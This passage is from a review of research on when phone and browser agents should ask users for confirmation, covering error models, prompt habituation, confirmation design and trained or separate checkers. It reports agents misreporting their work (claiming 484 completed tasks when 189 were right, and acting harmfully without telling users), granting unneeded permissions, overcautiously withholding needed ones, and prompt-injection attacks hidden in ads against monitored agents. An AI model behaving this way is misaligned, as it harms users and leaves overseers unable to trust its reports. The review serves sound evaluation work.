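However, every timed comparison contained a mistake. Each participant also had one run without a mistake, so that they would not always expect one. Extra checks can't save repeated work when the agent makes no mistakes, so the average saving in daily use would be smaller than 13.54 percent. By the researchers' accuracy figures, about a third of runs would have no mistakes. For a more reliable agent, that share would be much higher.

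None of the tasks took place on a phone, and the simulated agents had a fixed level of accuracy. The model also assumes that every check reveals whether something is wrong, which would mean *d* = 1. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials, though in two of these it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. The same difficulty arises when an agent chooses a drink the user never mentioned.

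The model's most serious limitation for phone agents is its assumption that every error can be fixed by redoing the step. In the model, a message to the wrong person is a step that takes a few seconds to repeat, but sending the right message doesn't recall the wrong one. A check after a payment is also too late to prevent it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors cause financial, social or irreversible harm, and suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

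### Acting first and correcting later

The best argument for silent execution is that users can often correct an error afterwards. The one-step rule leaves this out. Let *n* be the chance that the user notices the error without being asked, and *k* the cost of correcting it then. The agent should now ask only when

(1 − *p*)[*nk* + (*d* − *n*)*L*] > *c*

If the user is as likely to notice the error afterwards as when asked, *d* equals *n* and the *L* term disappears. The question then saves only the trouble of a late correction. Suppose an agent might play the wrong version of a song, and the user would hear the mistake immediately and could fix it in five seconds. A question that takes five seconds to answer can't be worth asking, because answering it takes as long as fixing the error, and the agent may have been right.

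*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an agent that makes this comparison. It generates several possible meanings of the user's request, then simulates how the user would answer a question and how they would correct an immediate action. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, where a simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often estimated that asking first had no benefit.

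Asking more questions did not always produce better results. In a test of household planning, where nobody corrected the agent afterwards, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. An agent trained to ask clarifying questions asked about five times as many questions and satisfied 44 percent. REVOIR also did about 6 percent better than an agent that always asked.

The case for not interrupting the user is also stronger because most actions in the existing collections of phone tasks had minimal impact and agents are becoming more reliable. If an agent never recovers from a mistake, it must get about 99 percent of steps right to complete 90 percent of 14-step orders. Under the model from Zhou and colleagues, the recommendation at that accuracy was a single check at the end, even for a 16-step task.

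The argument is convincing for songs, searches and drafts, but it depends on the user noticing the error in time and being able to fix it easily. If the user would never notice, *n* is zero and the formula becomes the original one-step rule. This could happen with the garden watering system or an unwanted default in an order. The formula also becomes the original rule if correcting the error is as bad for the user as leaving it, so that *k* equals *L*, as with a payment that nobody can recover. In these cases, the chance of a later correction gives the agent no reason to stay silent.

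An agent should decide whether to ask based on its accuracy at the kind of step it is about to take, not its average accuracy. If it gets 99 percent of its taps right but only half of the values it infers, it should use the lower figure when deciding whether to ask about an inferred value. More reasoning won't necessarily lead an agent to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions when they had more time to reason, and did not adapt well to whether a question would help.

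For a pizza order, the agent could open the app, search for the restaurant and fill the cart without asking, because the user can still change everything. If the user hasn't given a size and the agent has little evidence of which one they want, a question at the start may save it from building the wrong order. The agent should then confirm the order before paying, while the user can still correct it easily. But the user has to check the size, topping, address and price all at once, and may approve the order after looking only at the price.

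## Whether users catch the error when they are asked

A confirmation prevents an error only if the user notices that something is wrong. The chance that the user notices, *d* in the one-step rule, varies widely between studies. When SOVITE highlighted the values in a request, ten people who knew they were looking for errors fixed 57 of 60. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did not know what the researchers were measuring. Each tester received one approval request that contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it.

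The two tasks were very different, so how carefully people looked can't explain the whole gap. But someone who has delegated a pizza order is probably more like the testers than like a person searching for errors.

### Checking a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI shows the user its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a final summary. The user can edit the plan or take over the browser, and must approve irreversible actions.

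In the initial study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time, which encouraged them to divide their attention. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
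| Work out how much annual aquarium passes would save a family | 12 | 10 |

Participants could correct the agent or try again, so both the agent and a person had missed each wrong result. The researchers also marked generously, accepting the default for anything a participant had not specified.

The pizza error happened because one participant trusted the agent's log. The participant had ordered garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The log listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

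In the aquarium task, the agent often could not find the price of a youth ticket. In six attempts it estimated the price, and only three participants noticed. None of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price, and only two participants noticed that. The agent inferred both values, and a user can't see either one in the total saving.

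For the next study, the researchers made three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text linked to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used them to judge finished tasks. They caught 39 percent of the wrong results with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that the list works better. People who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

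The final study compared the ordinary log with a version that added the list of requirements and assumptions. Twelve new participants judged four results with each version, two right and two wrong. When they correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it. But the published averages imply that they caught the same number of errors with either version, 13 of 24. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the list and 3.6 without it.

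The green ticks beside requirements listed as met may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

Users would probably catch fewer errors in daily use than the study's participants, who caught about half. The researchers asked participants directly whether each result was correct and gave them about five minutes and free use of a browser, but few people would spend that long checking a pizza order.

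### Watching the agent work

A user can also watch the agent and step in before it finishes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 16 imitation websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the tasks on the other eight. They approved an action by letting the recording continue and rejected it by skipping.

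According to the paper's text, people did better when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table of results shows improvement in 10, a tie at 100 percent in 4 and a worse result in 2. The largest gain was with the ticked box, which 33 percent of people avoided on their own and 80 percent when supervising.

Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier part of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in those 11 tasks, but between 25 and 82 percent of the time in the five where it had asked. These five designs were also the ones that most often misled people working alone, but the results still show that asking users did not ensure they would decide well.

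Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants focused on what the agent had selected and reported noticing fewer manipulations than when they worked alone. One said of the products the agent had not chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, often missing some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also felt less in control and disliked the agent choosing among several good options without consulting them.

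People often delegate a task so that they can do something else. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 participants solve sums while an agent copied students' scores from a table into a spreadsheet. The researchers made the agent enter two wrong scores in each column of 16. Participants lost 12 points for each wrong score and gained three for each right one, so they had a good reason to check.

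Users followed the agent's progress in one of three ways: an ordinary chat window, a small window that stayed visible and showed text updates, or Sidekick, which added a screenshot and a colour to the small window. An AI model compared the screen before and after each action, and the colour changed from green towards red as consecutive failures built up. When the user returned to the agent, Sidekick also gave a summary in speech and pictures of what it had done.

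| Display | Errors left in the spreadsheet | Time per check | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 2.51 | 12.8 seconds | 148.3 |
| Text window | 2.32 | 10.5 seconds | 138.9 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 8.6 seconds | 162.6 |

Sidekick nearly halved the errors without taking more of the user's time. Its lead over the chat window in total score could be due to chance. The text window did no better than the chat window. Its colour never changed, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine".

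The summary may have revealed more of the wrong scores than the window's colour did, because the window turned yellow only after more than three consecutive failures. Sidekick's task was also easier than that of a phone agent that has to infer a value, because the correct scores were in a table.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Asking often can lower the chance that users catch an error, because people respond less to something that keeps repeating, an effect called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a study in which people's brain responses to security warnings were already weaker at the second showing and kept falling with repetition. In another study, 53 percent of participants clicked past a warning on a banking site and entered their passwords. People who learn to ignore warnings in one system may do the same in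 a similar one, although their attention recovers after a break.

Earlier studies found the same problem with app permissions and consent dialogs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens when installing an app. They also cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looked like familiar boilerplate.

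The older evidence is mixed. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) reports that a 2019 replication of one warning study did not reproduce the original habituation effect. The replication offered participants money, so it is unclear whether the original finding was wrong or the payment kept people attentive.

Most recent data on agents come from programmers. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because refusing the dangerous command was always the right answer. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

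Phone users may catch more errors than the testers did, because the testers had no real files to lose and a computer command is harder to judge than a pizza size. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But if phone users caught errors as rarely as the testers did, it would not be worth asking even about the 50-euro payment to Anna under the one-step rule.

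Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in their earliest reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest, while the average number of comments fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved enough to justify the higher approval rate.

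People who tire of prompts may also turn them off. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

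*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may keep approving an agent's actions because they are tired or under pressure to finish, not because they trust the agent more. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

People examine some questions more closely than others. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They may want to improve the plan even if it isn't wrong, but they are evidently not just pressing "Yes". Plans may get more attention because they are less frequent, or because they contain choices that users care about.

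### What a useful confirmation shows

Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a request affects people's decisions. They had 80 people approve or refuse actions by an agent, such as sending a file to an auditor. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals, but the file contained individual invoice entries. Each participant saw one of four versions:

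| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Allowed actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact values, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

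Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, about a quarter of the forbidden actions got through, and people took twice as long to answer it as they took to answer the shortest version.

A phone agent can apply this to an order. Suppose it has put a large pizza in the cart and asks, "Continue?" The user has to open the cart or trust the agent. It could instead show this:

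> Large pepperoni, £14, to your old address: you did not give a size.

Each part of this message can expose a different error:

| Information | In the pizza order | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The value, not the step | "Large pepperoni, £14" instead of "Tap Add to cart" | The size or price is wrong |
| Where the value came from | The address is from an old order | The user has moved |
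| What the agent inferred | "You did not give a size" | The agent chose the size itself |

The message still doesn't show the alternatives. Buttons for a small, medium or large pizza, each with its price, would let the user correct the size in one tap. They would also make it harder to answer out of habit, because a user can tap "Yes" without reading but has to look at the sizes to pick one.

The software should take the values in its message from the app, not from the agent's plan. If the agent aimed at "Small" and hit "Medium", its plan would still contain "Small", but the cart would contain a medium pizza. The missing item in the Magentic-UI study illustrates this risk. The message should also quote the request as the speech software transcribed it, to help the user catch a misheard word.

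*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can recover from an action, with stronger warnings when they can't. For the pizza order, the message could include the restaurant's cancellation deadline.

A more detailed message takes longer to read, can hide the one doubtful value and can create false confidence. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in planning and carrying out the tasks helped people correct errors, but it did not make their trust match the quality of the results, and plausible plans could mislead them.

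It therefore makes sense to show only the values that are uncertain or would have serious consequences if wrong. However, the agent may leave out a value it should have shown. If it never noticed that the app offered a choice of crust, it can't report that the user didn't choose one. None of these studies tested a message like the pizza example on a phone, so it is unclear how many more errors users would catch.

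### Alternatives to asking first

An agent can also give the user a chance to correct an error without asking for approval beforehand. The options repair different errors:

| Option | Errors it can repair | Errors it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | A changed setting, a wrong alarm, or a deleted note if the phone kept a copy | A message someone has read, or a payment the recipient won't return |
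| Delayed sending | A wrong recipient or text that the user notices during the delay | The same mistake if the user notices later |
| Draft | A wrong message or order that the user notices before sending it | A mistake the user overlooks when sending it |
| Spending cap | A payment or order above the limit | A wrong size, address or recipient below the limit |
| Summary afterwards | An order the user can still cancel, or a setting they can change | Harm that has already happened |

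Undo works equally well for wrong taps and wrong values, and it requires nothing from the user when the agent is right. It would also cover most individual actions: *measuring ai agent autonomy in production* (tianpan.co, 2025) reports an analysis of agents in use in which only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. But one irreversible step in an order, the payment, is enough to cause a loss. The user also has to notice the error in time, and the worst errors may be the hardest to notice, as participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues judged.

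Delayed sending gives the user a short time to cancel a message or payment, but it helps only if the user is looking at the phone and can see what is wrong. A user might notice a wrong recipient from "Sending to Anna Berg in 10 seconds" but not from "Sending in 10 seconds".

When the user is away, a draft is safer because nothing happens until they return. Gemini effectively prepares a draft when it fills a cart and leaves the payment to the user. The user still has to read the draft, and may send it out of habit, as with any other confirmation. Drafts also leave the user with some of the work they delegated.

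A spending cap doesn't require the user to be paying attention when the error happens. With a £20 limit, the agent could not buy ten pizzas by mistake, but it could still buy a £14 large pizza for someone who wanted a small one. The closest evidence comes from *Options, Not Clicks*, which tested a system for setting limits on files and recipients in advance. Its 16 participants wrote 48 rules, and the software correctly enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. A limit in pounds avoids that problem. A list of approved recipients would also help, because it could block a payment to a stranger, though not one to the wrong Anna if both Annas were on the list.

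Automated checks can also replace many questions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a separate AI agent reviews a coding agent's risky actions. In the paper's example, 720 of 10,000 actions would otherwise have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of these, and the coding agent found a safer alternative for four more, which left three questions for the user. Users who see fewer questions may become less habituated to them. But such a reviewer looks mainly for harm and for conflicts with the user's instructions, so it would probably miss a value that the agent inferred wrongly but that does no harm.

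A summary afterwards interrupts the user least, but it often comes too late, and it depends on the agent reporting its actions accurately. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that saw evidence on the screen that an action would cause harm. In one condition, they carried out the action without telling the user in 76.7 percent of runs, and carried it out and told the user in 1.3 percent. A summary would be more reliable if separate software compiled it from the final order, message or setting.

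Such a summary can still help the user prevent the next error. If it shows that the agent took the address from an old order, the user can correct the address before ordering again, even if it is too late to redirect this pizza.

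## How current agents decide whether to ask

Developers have tried four ways to make an agent ask at the right time. They have written fixed rules for certain kinds of action, trained the agent to ask, had it pause when it finds a choice that belongs to the user, and added a separate checker that judges each action. Each approach can let a wrong action through or interrupt the user needlessly. Most tests measure the wrong actions much better than the needless interruptions.

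### Fixed rules in products

A fixed rule makes the agent stop at a certain kind of action, such as a payment, a login or a deletion, however sure it is. Gemini's app automation has such rules at the start and end of a task. Singh tried it on a Pixel 10 in November 2026 and had to give permission for each app before Gemini could use it. At the end, Gemini left Singh to review the checkout page and pay.

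Between those two points, the model has to decide for itself when to ask. Gemini checked Uber fares to the airport without trouble, but adding groceries and repeating an old coffee order took what Singh calls "a bit of back-and-forth". One person's errands can't show how often Gemini asks when it should.

Google's Gemini Tasks has different rules because it can make purchases itself. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reports that users can set a budget and that Gemini needs approval before it gives out payment or private account information. Tasks can also phone businesses. In Google's example, it called two car dealerships and booked a service appointment for a time when the user's calendar was free. Neither rule would necessarily stop it from booking the wrong day, since a booking may involve no payment or private account details.

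A fixed rule is easy to understand and doesn't rely on the agent noticing its own mistakes. But it depends only on the kind of action, regardless of how doubtful the values are. If Gemini puts the wrong size of pizza in the cart, the user sees the same sort of checkout page as for a correct order, and may have stopped reading such pages closely. Someone who reorders the same coffee every day has to review and pay for it every time, even if Gemini never gets it wrong.

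Google does not appear to have published how often users correct an order at checkout, how often Gemini asks an unnecessary question, or how often it fails to ask when it should. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether Google's rules stop the agent in the right places.

### Permission pop-ups

Apps often ask for access to the microphone, contacts or location, and an agent could follow a fixed rule of leaving these requests to the user. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested what happens when the model decides for itself. The researchers used 67 tasks in five Android apps and replaced the screen at the third step with a permission pop-up. Each task ran four times, with a different pop-up each time. For a user setting an alarm in the Clock app, these were:

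- **Needed:** notifications, so that the alarm can alert the user.
- **Weakly relevant:** location, to update the time zone and show the weather.
- **Irrelevant:** contacts, to share alarm reminders with friends and family.
- **Excessive:** the microphone, to turn off alarms by voice.

The agent was supposed to allow the first and refuse the other three or leave them to the user. Four models each did 268 runs, 1,072 in total. The researchers then repeated the test with two added instructions. The short one told the agent to ask itself whether the task required the permission. The longer one told it to identify the task and the permission, judge whether the permission was strictly necessary, and deny it if not.

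| Model | Needed permissions granted: no instruction / short / longer | Unneeded permissions granted: no instruction / short / longer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 94.0% / 31.8% | 69.2% / 22.7% / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.5% / 92.6% / 52.9% | 56.1% / 18.2% / 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 68.2% / 27.9% | 26.8% / 15.7% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 34.9% / 16.2% | 25.6% / 2.6% / 0% |

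The short instruction worked well for Gemini and Qwen, but with it GPT-5 failed to make about half of the grants it should have made. The longer instruction nearly eliminated unneeded grants but also eliminated most of the needed ones. Withholding a needed grant is also a poor result, because it can leave an alarm, for example, unable to notify anyone.

The wording of the instruction affected which permissions the model granted, in ways that were hard to predict. In a smaller test on eight Calendar tasks, Gemini granted all eight needed permissions and none of the eight irrelevant ones when given a few worked examples. With a verifier-style instruction, it granted only two of the needed ones.

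Another experiment suggests that the models gave too little weight to an app's stated reason for a request. In a pop-up, Calendar asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. The four models granted this request in 6 of 41 runs during a music task, but in 43 of 56 runs during a calendar task, apparently because the app's name matched the task.

Some of the labels are debatable, since a traveller may well want the Clock app to know the time zone. However, three experts judged the pop-ups without seeing the models' choices, and a majority agreed that the agent should not approve any of the unneeded permissions on its own. The rates count only explicit grants, so they don't show how often an agent that withheld permission left the decision to the user.

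### Requests that cannot be carried out

An agent should also stop when the request contradicts itself or doesn't fit the screen, as with the instruction to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that holds four. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested whether agents do this on 1,696 altered requests. Some contradicted themselves, such as a request to click the delete button to save a file. Others conflicted with the screenshot, such as a request to click the red button when every button was blue. The right response was to end the task and report the conflict.

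Ten models correctly handled an average of about 74 percent of ordinary requests but stopped in fewer than 10 percent of the conflicting ones. Sometimes the conflict appeared in a model's reasoning, but the model acted anyway.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to check the request against common sense and the screen before acting. The second, ConflictGuard, adds a change to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. Huang and colleagues compared these activations for matched pairs of workable and conflicting requests to find a direction, *d*, that marks a conflict. They found a second direction, *v*, that makes the model more likely to stop. If the current activations, *h*, are similar enough to *d*, ConflictGuard replaces *h* in selected layers with

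*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. It uses a separate *d* for each of the two kinds of conflict.

| Model and remedy | Ordinary requests handled correctly | Stopped when the request contradicted itself | Stopped when it conflicted with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5, instruction | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
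| Claude Sonnet 4.6, instruction | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, instruction | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

The instruction only slightly reduced success on ordinary requests, unlike the longer instruction in the permission study. ConflictGuard did better still, but only because it changed the model's activations selectively. Applying the change to every request cut Qwen3-VL-8B's success on ordinary ones from about 71 to 46 percent. ConflictGuard also needs access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't add it to GPT-5 or Claude.

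These results come from tests on single screens. A further test used 50 impossible tasks in which the conflict became clear only after several steps, for example when the agent reached a page and the item was not there. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2 percent of these tasks on its own, 12 percent with the instruction and 36 percent with ConflictGuard.

### Training an agent to ask

Some agents in AmbiBench could not ask the user questions, so instructing them to ask would not have helped. Training can give an agent this ability and teach it when to use it.

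*VeriOS* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to classify the situation before it acts. If the screen is normal, the agent goes ahead. If something has gone wrong on the device, the action is sensitive, information is missing, or several options fit the request, it asks the user. It then uses the answer to choose an action, and is not allowed to ask again at that step.

The researchers split each training example into two parts. In one, the model received a request and a screenshot and learned to classify the situation and write the question. In the other, it also received the question and the user's answer, and learned which action to take. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct classifications, questions and actions.

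Without this training, models classified 46.5 to 61.0 percent of the test screens correctly, compared with about 44 percent for a program that always answered "normal". After the first stage of training, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 80.2 percent.

The next table compares the final 32-billion-parameter agent with the model it started from. The numbers of screens follow from the published percentages.

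| Situation | Screens | Correct actions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Correct actions, VeriOS-Agent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several options | 42 | 9.5% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 14 | 14.3% | 73.2% |
| Problem on the device | 22 | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 77.8% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 82 | 61.0% | 70.1% |

The biggest gain came where information was missing, although 14 screens is a very small test. The original model's high score on sensitive actions doesn't show that it asked the user, because a model could probably score by acting without asking if the user would have agreed to the action.

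Wu and colleagues report an overall score of 73.8 percent for their trained agent, against 54.0 percent for the best untrained model. The trained agent's score is a plain average of the five rows, while the untrained model's score counts every screen equally. If every screen counts equally for both, the trained agent scores about 70 percent, which is still a large improvement.

The better result on normal screens suggests that the agent didn't learn to ask all the time. But Wu and colleagues don't report how many unnecessary questions it asked, and a failure on a normal screen could be either an unnecessary question or a wrong tap.

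In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) made asking the user one of the agent's ordinary actions. Their 3-billion-parameter model can tap, swipe, type or use *call_user*, which sends the user a question. They first trained it on 975 screens where a person had judged that the agent needed the user, and on 3,000 ordinary examples. They then had it produce four answers for each example and trained it to favour the ones with higher rewards. An answer earned points for the correct format, the right type of action and the right details. For a question, the points for details depended on how closely the wording matched a reference question.

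The test had 190 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, such as sending money or responding to the remark "One of my socks is torn". The fully trained agent asked correctly in 52.6 percent of them, compared with 5.8 percent for the best other model, but it completed just 7.9 percent, or about 15 tasks. It still opened the wrong apps, misread pages and missed buttons, and asking good questions doesn't fix those errors.

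After the first stage alone, the agent asked correctly in 27.9 percent of tasks, but it also often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to carry on. Ai and colleagues found these unnecessary requests by reading the runs. They could not have properly measured how often they occurred, because they had designed all 190 tasks to require a question.

A separate test, AndroidControl, gives a rough limit on how often the final agent asked unnecessary questions. When the instructions spelled out each step, the agent chose the right type of action 91.0 percent of the time, so at most 9 percent of its actions could have been unnecessary questions. When the instructions were less detailed, it chose the right type 71.9 percent of the time, which raises the limit to about 28 percent.

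The researchers also had about 200 people in stations, schools and shopping malls rate the agents out of five. The final version averaged 2.25 and the first-stage version 1.45. Participants complained that the first-stage version's repeated questions were redundant.

### Pausing at choices

An agent can also look for choices without first deciding whether an action is risky. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Morae* for blind and low-vision people, who may not see the options an agent passes over. Morae works in a web browser, but the problem is the same on a phone.

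The researchers first had four blind and low-vision people use an ordinary browser agent for a week. The agent reported that it had completed 484 tasks, but only 189 were right. In 113 it had made a clear mistake. In the other 182 the request had left something open, and the agent had made the choice without asking. For example, a participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several with the same price but different flavours and ratings. Interviews about a sample of tasks showed that in 95 percent of such cases, participants had not known there was a choice.

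Morae uses GPT-4o to look for these choices at every step:

1. It carries out any actions that have to come first, such as sorting the products by price.
2. It writes itself questions about possible ambiguity, such as whether more than one product fits the request, and answers them.
3. If an answer is yes and it knows enough about the options, it pauses and shows them as buttons or fields. If it doesn't know enough, it gathers more details.
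4. If no answer is yes, it continues.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the first study, half of which required a pause. In the table, precision is the share of an agent's pauses that came at the right step of a task that needed one. Recall is the share of necessary pauses that the agent made.

| Agent | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
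| GPT-4o with an instruction to pause | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Morae without the first step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Morae missed about 30 percent of the necessary pauses, and about 40 percent of the pauses it made were unnecessary or too early. Without the first step, two-thirds of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. Sorting the products before asking makes sense, because the user can't choose among the cheapest ones until the agent has found them.

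The test of Operator is a rare outside measurement of when a commercial agent pauses for the user. Operator missed about 41 percent of the necessary pauses but did better than Morae on tasks that needed no pauses. That lead may have little to do with pausing, because OpenAI had trained Operator specifically to operate screens. The test dates from 2025, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's current agents.

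Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried three agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the agent from the first study. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences. But tasks took an average of 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator. All ten still preferred Morae. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

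*ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of the details a task requires. When a user asks for a taro milk tea for under 14 yuan, it works out which details the order needs, takes what it can from the request and asks the user for the rest. If a later screen offers a choice that isn't on the list, ReInAgent adds it and asks about it. It also compares the list with the screen after each action, so it can ask the user what to do if the tea costs more than 14 yuan.

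Jia and colleagues tested ReInAgent on 90 tasks in shopping, food delivery, flight and hotel apps. Given notes on how to use each app, it completed 74. It detected 32 of the 41 conflicts between the request and what the app offered, or 78 percent. When the researchers removed the check against the screen, it detected only 56 percent.

This design could lead to unnecessary questions, which the evaluation didn't count. The agent decides which details an order requires, and if it lists too many, the user has to answer questions about things they don't care about. Morae, by contrast, can label a possible ambiguity "not important" and continue without asking.

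### A separate checker

An agent that has misunderstood a request may not recognize that it should ask. A separate checker may notice the mistake because it doesn't share the agent's reasoning. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained small models to check each action before the agent carries it out. The checker can block an action and report to the agent which limit it was about to cross. The agent then continues with the task, without the checker asking the user.

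MobileGrail runs on the phone, so what's on the screen doesn't have to leave the device. It takes as input the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps running notes of what the user has authorised, what conflicts with that, and what the agent has already done.

In the paper's example, a user authorises a transfer to someone whose number is in a WhatsApp chat. The agent reads the number at step 2 but selects the wrong recipient at step 6. By then, the checker no longer has access to step 2, but its notes include the number. The money is sent only when the agent taps "Confirm" at step 9. MobileGrail can block any action from step 6 onwards and has to block step 9 at the latest.

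The checker learns to make two separate judgements, "unsafe" and "block". "Unsafe" applies to the action that does the damage, while "block" can apply to an earlier step. The judgements are separate because labelling every step towards a bad transfer as unsafe might have taught the checker to flag opening a banking app.

The test used 210 runs in which an agent broke a limit, each matched with a harmless run containing the same operations:

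| Checker | Violations identified and blocked | Violations let through | Harmless tasks blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail, based on Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% |

Training greatly reduced the needless blocks, but MobileGrail still missed a fifth of the violations. Gemini did much better at avoiding both errors, but it runs on a server, which would receive every screen, including messages and payments.

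A needless block disrupts the user less than a needless question if the agent can recover from it alone. In a live test of 110 tasks, many of them containing attacks, adding MobileGrail raised the number of completed tasks from 48 to 58. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, while partly successful ones rose from 12 to 18 because the checker interrupted some attacks before they finished. The fastest version of the checker took a median of 4.7 seconds per action on a phone, which would add over a minute to a 14-tap order.

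MobileGrail may be less useful against ordinary wrong values. Zhang and colleagues generated the violations from attack scenarios, such as instructions hidden in an advertisement. The notes also treat a detail as authorised if the user left it open and the agent found it on the phone. This is sensible for the number in the WhatsApp chat, but an agent might find an old delivery address the same way, and the checker would then have no basis for flagging it.

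### Acting, asking or staying silent

Some assistants also act without a request, so they have to decide whether to do anything. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on this choice and on vague requests. The agents saw a log of a simulated user's past actions but not the user's preferences, which they could learn by asking.

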